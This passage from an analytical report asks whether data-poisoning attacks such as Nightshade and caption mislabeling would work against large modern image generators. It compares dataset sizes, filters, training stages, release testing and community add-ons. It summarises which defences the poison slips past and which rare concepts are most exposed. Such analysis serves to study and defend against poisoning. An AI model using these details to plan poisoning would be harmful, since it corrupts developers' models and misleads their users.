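The table compares the size of several datasets with the larger figure for the Nightshade update set. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a recent generator whose developers kept about 1.3 billion pairs, and *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes an Arabic AI system with a much smaller image dataset. The last two columns assume that 0.164% of the images in each dataset are related to an attacked concept, which is the average share in the Nightshade paper.

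| Dataset | Images after filtering | Related images for an average concept | 100 poison samples relative to related images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Nearly 5 billion | 8.2 million | 0.001% |
| Mage-Flow | 1.3 billion | 2.1 million | 0.005% |
| MONET | 103.8 million | 170,000 | 0.06% |
| Fanar 2.0 | 480,000 | 790 | 13% |
| Nightshade update set | 100,000 | 164 | 61% |

For a dataset the size of HunyuanImage 3.0's, the earlier extrapolation of 20,000 poison samples for an average concept would rise to about 164,000.

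Real datasets won't match that average exactly, because developers deliberately change how common each concept is. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes using a large list of categories to correct the shortage of rare ones. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes searching by keyword for more pictures of categories that its model drew badly. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of recent systems, describes such active searches as increasingly necessary for rare concepts. The clean images they add make poisoning harder, but a keyword search could also bring in poisoned images that the first collection missed.

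### Do new captions remove the poison?

Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024. For three of them, SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX, they found no concrete information about the training data or captions. Nine of the other ten used images from the internet. Eight of the ten used machine-written captions, which undo plain dirty-label poison. Of those eight, only OpenAI's and Google's relied on private captioning models. The rest used public ones, which an attacker can study.

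The Qwen team used a captioning model but still kept some original web captions, because they contain real-world knowledge, such as the names of plants and cartoon characters, that machine-written captions often lack. It screened the image-caption pairs it kept with two models similar to CLIP. In the Nightshade study, a filter of this kind caught 89% of dirty-label samples, so 110 out of every 1,000 would get through.

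Such a filter may do worse on obscure names, since a model that hasn't learned a plant's name can't detect that its caption is wrong. Obscure names also have few clean images to counteract the poison. If plain dirty-label poisoning still works on a large modern generator, it probably works on these names rather than on common words like "dog".

#### Nightshade images

Replacing captions with correct new ones does little against Nightshade, because it already pairs a picture of a dog with a caption about a dog. Shan and colleagues replaced every caption in a poisoned dataset with one from BLIP, an image-captioning model. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points, both for SDXL and for the model trained from scratch. It fell by less than 4 points when they removed pairs whose image and caption seemed not to match, and by less than 5 when they removed pairs with unusually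 high training loss.

These drops might have been larger if the attack had used fewer poison samples. The researchers used 300 per concept, rather than the headline 100. The matching filter caught 47% of them, and the remaining 159 were still enough for a high success rate. With 100 samples, about 53 would have remained. Judging by the paper's success rates for 50 and 100 samples, the filter might have lowered the smaller attack's success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points.

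In an update set of 100,000 pairs with 100 poison samples, the matching filter would discard about 10,000 clean pairs to catch 47 poisoned ones. A developer would be unlikely to do this just to stop poisoning, but many already use such filters to improve their data. LightShed, a tool from researchers at the University of Cambridge and two other universities, detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy in tests, so developers could probably remove them, at least until Nightshade changed.

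Training captions have also become much longer since the Nightshade study. Those for HunyuanImage 3.0 ranged from about 30 to 1,000 words. Nightshade's captions focus on the target concept, and the attack may be weaker when "dog" is one word among several hundred. Neither Chicago study tested training captions that long.

#### Mislabeled images

The mislabeling attack relies on the captioning model making a mistake, so a later check of the caption can expose it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the filter for mismatched pairs removed all the basic poison but hardly any of the poison they had adapted to it. Compressing the images before captioning cut the basic attack's success rate to 4%, but the adapted attack still got through. For the adapted attacks, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the defence in detail, but large companies rarely publish their exact filters and thresholds,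 so a real attacker would have to guess.

Some developers now use stronger caption checks than the ones in these tests. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) used a vision-language model to compare each caption with its picture and remove captions that mentioned things the picture didn't show. But this model had also written some of the captions, so it might miss its own mistakes. The Hunyuan team used separate tools to identify text and named things in each picture, and kept a sample only if the results matched the caption.

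A check by an unrelated model would probably catch most of the basic poison, which fooled captioning models other than its intended one less than 1% of the time. But it would miss some of the images that Wu and colleagues designed to fool unfamiliar models. Microsoft's commercial service gave these images the false caption 42% of the time, and Google's did so 45% of the time.

Using several captioning models, as the developers of MONET did, gives mixed results. Wu and colleagues had three models caption each image and tested two ways of choosing among the captions. When the choice involved a good deal of randomness, 38% of the adapted poison images got the false caption and the attack succeeded 60% of the time. When the developer always took the caption that CLIP rated best, 99% got the false caption and the attack succeeded 84% of the time.

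The most thorough defence in the study used a diffusion model to clean every image before captioning. It cut false captions to 1.7%, but made the captions of ordinary images so much worse that a standard quality filter would discard over a quarter of the dataset. Cleaning 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics card, so cleaning 5 billion would take about 7,000 years on the same card.

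### How do several stages of training change the attack?

Large developers train a generator in stages, which doesn't fit neatly into the experiments' two categories of training from scratch and continued training. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes its model's stages in unusual detail, and the table compares them with the continued training of Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the mislabeling study. The number of images processed is steps multiplied by images per step, so an image used twice is counted twice.

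| Training | Steps | Images per step | Images processed | Learning rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-Image-2.0, pretraining | 700,000 | 16,000–32,000 | 11–22 billion | 0.0001 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, continued pretraining | 250,000 | 4,000–16,000 | 1–4 billion | 0.00002 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, fine-tuning | 10,000 | 4,000–16,000 | 40–160 million | 0.00001 |
| Mislabeling study, continued training | 5,000 | 256 | 1.3 million | 0.0001 |

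The Qwen team doesn't disclose how many different images it used. If its pretraining set was about as large as HunyuanImage 3.0's, the model trained on each image only two to four times, compared with about 100 times in the mislabeling study. A poison sample in pretraining would therefore have far fewer chances to change the model, and long further training could weaken any effect it had.

The fine-tuning stage may resemble the experiments more closely. If the team used a million pictures for it, the model saw each one 40 to 160 times, with no later ordinary training on captioned images to counteract their effect. The learning rate was a tenth of the one in the mislabeling study, but poisoned images that reached this stage could still have a large effect.

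Fine-tuning is also the hardest stage for poisoned images to reach. The Qwen team filtered its fine-tuning data more strictly than the earlier data and selected some of it by hand. In *JoyAI-Image*, human experts set the quality standards for the fine-tuning data. Careful selection isn't a complete defence, because a person might see nothing wrong with a Nightshade image, but it gives pictures from unknown sources far fewer chances to get in.

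Datasets for later training stages can also be very large. The same Tencent group set aside 1 billion images for the stages after pretraining of a video generator that also trains on still images, according to the *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025). That is 10,000 times the larger figure for the Nightshade update set.

#### New image encoders

Nightshade's alterations target a generator's image encoder, and developers keep changing their encoders. Qwen-Image-2.0 and HunyuanImage 3.0 each use an encoder that shrinks the sides of a picture by a factor of 16, instead of the 8 common in earlier models. The Qwen team trained its own encoder, and Tencent used an internal one. Someone who posts images before such a model comes out can't tailor them to its encoder, so the poison has to be made for another model and will work only if it transfers.

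A new encoder usually requires the denoiser to learn a new kind of latent, so the Qwen team probably trained most of Qwen-Image-2.0 from scratch. The Hunyuan team started from a language model that was already trained and taught it to generate pictures in several stages. In both cases the generator had to learn what a dog looks like from the new data, so the from-scratch experiments are the better comparison for pretraining.

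Both teams also trained first on images shrunk to about 256 pixels. Shan and colleagues made their poison at 512 by 512 pixels, and shrinking the images could blur the faint alterations. None of the defences in their paper involved resizing.

#### Training on preferences

After fine-tuning, both teams trained their models further on human preferences. One of the Qwen team's automatic judges gives low scores to pictures that omit or contradict part of the prompt. If "dog" produced a cat, this training should push the model back towards dogs.

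How well that works would depend on how complete the poisoning is and whether the training prompts include the affected word. A model that still draws a dog one time in twenty gives the judge something to reward, whereas a model that never does gives it nothing to build on. Neither Chicago study put a poisoned model through this kind of training, so its effect on poisoning is unknown. (Attackers can also poison the preference data itself, as *The Alignment Illusion* showed.)

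### Would the developer notice before release?

Release tests are good at finding general damage but could easily miss a single corrupted word. The Hunyuan team compared its model with others on 1,000 prompts, using more than 100 professional evaluators. If one prompt in a thousand mentions a particular word, a test of that size has a 63% chance of including it. Even then, the word would probably produce only one or two bad pictures, which would hardly change the average score. Very common words would appear more often, but they are also the hardest to poison.

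The team's automatic test was more detailed. It split 500 prompts into 3,500 points to check, such as the main object and its attributes. This could detect a cat generated in place of a dog, but most words don't appear in the 500 prompts.

Developers can also find problems after release. The Qwen team collects failures from its own tests and from users, then tries to work out the cause. If the model seems to lack knowledge of something, the team builds a dataset to fill the gap. This could repair a poisoned word even if nobody realised that poison was the cause. It would also be more focused than the training on random clean pairs that Shan and colleagues tested.

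If repair fails, the developer can go back to an earlier version, which Shan and colleagues describe as one of the few options left once a model has trained on poison. How much training is lost depends on when the poison entered. For Qwen-Image-2.0, returning to the version just before fine-tuning would discard about 1% of the training steps in the table. If the poison was in the first pretraining stage, every later version would have inherited it, and the developer would have to start from an older model or train a new one. A company could keep offering its previous model in the meantime, so users might never see the damaged one.

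### What don't developers disclose?

The companies with the most widely used generators tend to publish the least about them. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0* report describes leading systems as predominantly closed, including Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image. To estimate how exposed a closed generator is to poisoning, we would need to know how many images it trained on, when and where the company collected them, and whether it kept any original captions. We would also need to know how many times the model saw each image and whether the company tests the model on individual words.

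Even detailed reports omit some information about training data. The Qwen team gave training steps and learning rates for Qwen-Image-2.0 but no total number of images. For the first Qwen-Image, it said only that it had billions of pairs, without giving the share that kept their web captions. The reports on these two models and on HunyuanImage 3.0 list no filter meant specifically for poison. The companies may still use one, since they have good reason to keep it secret.

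Some companies know about the research. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing, but don't report any replies. Wu and colleagues told Microsoft and Google about the mislabeling attack and sent sample images. Microsoft answered that the work had no security impact. Wu and colleagues don't give Microsoft's reasons, and the company may have been judging the risk to its captioning service rather than to generators that train on the captions.

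### Which systems are most like the experiments?

**Community add-ons and fine-tunes** are closest in scale to the poisoning experiments. People train them on anything from a few pictures to a few thousand, nearly always starting from an open model that has already been trained. Chen and colleagues' study of add-ons cites an estimate that users of the sharing site Civitai train about 868,000 add-ons a month. The most popular add-ons have hundreds of thousands of downloads or more.

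People who make add-ons usually choose their own pictures, so poison scattered across the web is a smaller concern than a tampered dataset or add-on that someone shares deliberately. Experiments in which the attacker controls the data or the training therefore apply almost directly to add-ons. Chen and colleagues write that users tend to choose add-ons by their preview pictures and ratings, and that the hosting sites check visible content but lack tools for finding hidden behaviour in the weights.

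Smaller developers that update open models are the best match for Nightshade and the mislabeling attack. The first version of Fanar's image generator, for example, was a fine-tuned copy of Stable Cascade, an open model (*Fanar*, 2025). For the second version, the developers collected images from sources including Flickr and Google and kept about 37%, or roughly 480,000 image-text pairs. That is too few to train a competitive general-purpose generator from scratch, so they presumably adapted an existing model again.

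An average concept would have about 790 related images in a random dataset of that size. By the measure in the first table, 100 poison samples would give about a fifth of the ratio of poison to clean images in the Nightshade update set, and 500 would roughly match it. But Fanar's images aren't a random sample. The project concentrates on Arab and Islamic culture, so it may have thousands of pictures of a local landmark and hardly any of a fire hydrant.

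Fanar's developers also altered the pictures before training. They enlarged small images, used a generative model to fill in missing edges, and adjusted colour and contrast. Any of these changes might weaken Nightshade's alterations, and the published experiments don't cover this combination. So the reported success rate could be too high even for Fanar, the system most like those in the experiments.

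Poisoning experiments least resemble the way large developers train their models. These developers train on hundreds or thousands of times more data than smaller ones, repeat each image fewer times in pretraining, and use encoders that an attacker can't easily examine in advance. Even so, a few hundred poison samples might corrupt a rare name in such a model, though probably not a common word like "dog".

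*When AI art has no author* (Gordon, 2026), an MIT study, gives a little indirect evidence about very large datasets. It reports that removing individual images from the training data didn't change what the generators produced, so one altered picture is unlikely to have an effect by itself. But the finding concerns individual images, and poisoning relies on a group of images that all push the model in the same direction.

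### Has poisoning harmed a released generator?

People are trying to poison AI systems. Nightshade and Glaze together had almost nine million downloads by mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty data to AI companies' crawlers. The campaign supplies code with hidden errors, which could affect language models but not image generators, and the article reports no damage so far.

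The lack of a known case involving an image generator is weak evidence that poisoning doesn't work, because a successful attack might never become public. If an attack damaged the images for only one word, they would look like the many mistakes generators make anyway. Severe damage would probably show up in testing, and the company could then fix the model or go back to an older one without telling anyone. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to find the cause.

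The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that none has succeeded if a successful attack would be likely to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that poison has corrupted at least one word in a released generator. Hearing of no such case should lower that estimate to 47% if a case had a 10% chance of becoming public, or to 17% if it had an 80% chance. The chance is probably nearer the low end for a rare word and higher for a common one, since millions of users would notice if "dog" kept producing cats.

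The lack of public reports is also only weak evidence that large generators can resist a well-organised attack, because they may never have faced one. Download figures don't show how many altered pictures people posted, how many a developer collected, or which words those pictures targeted. Glaze accounts for an unknown share of the nine million downloads, and it is a poor tool for poisoning a base model. In the experiments, all the poison samples for a concept shared the same destination concept. Thousands of artists working separately might alter pictures of different things and push the model in different directions. Shan and colleagues suggested that owners could coordinate on shared terms, but no public record shows how many have done so.

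Nightshade's creators present the tool as a way to discourage companies from training on pictures without permission, so they can consider it a success even if it doesn't damage a generator. They argue that if a company detects Nightshade images and throws them out, the tool has worked as a "do-not-train" filter. That would satisfy an artist who wants to keep pictures out of a dataset, even though the generator would show no sign of poisoning.
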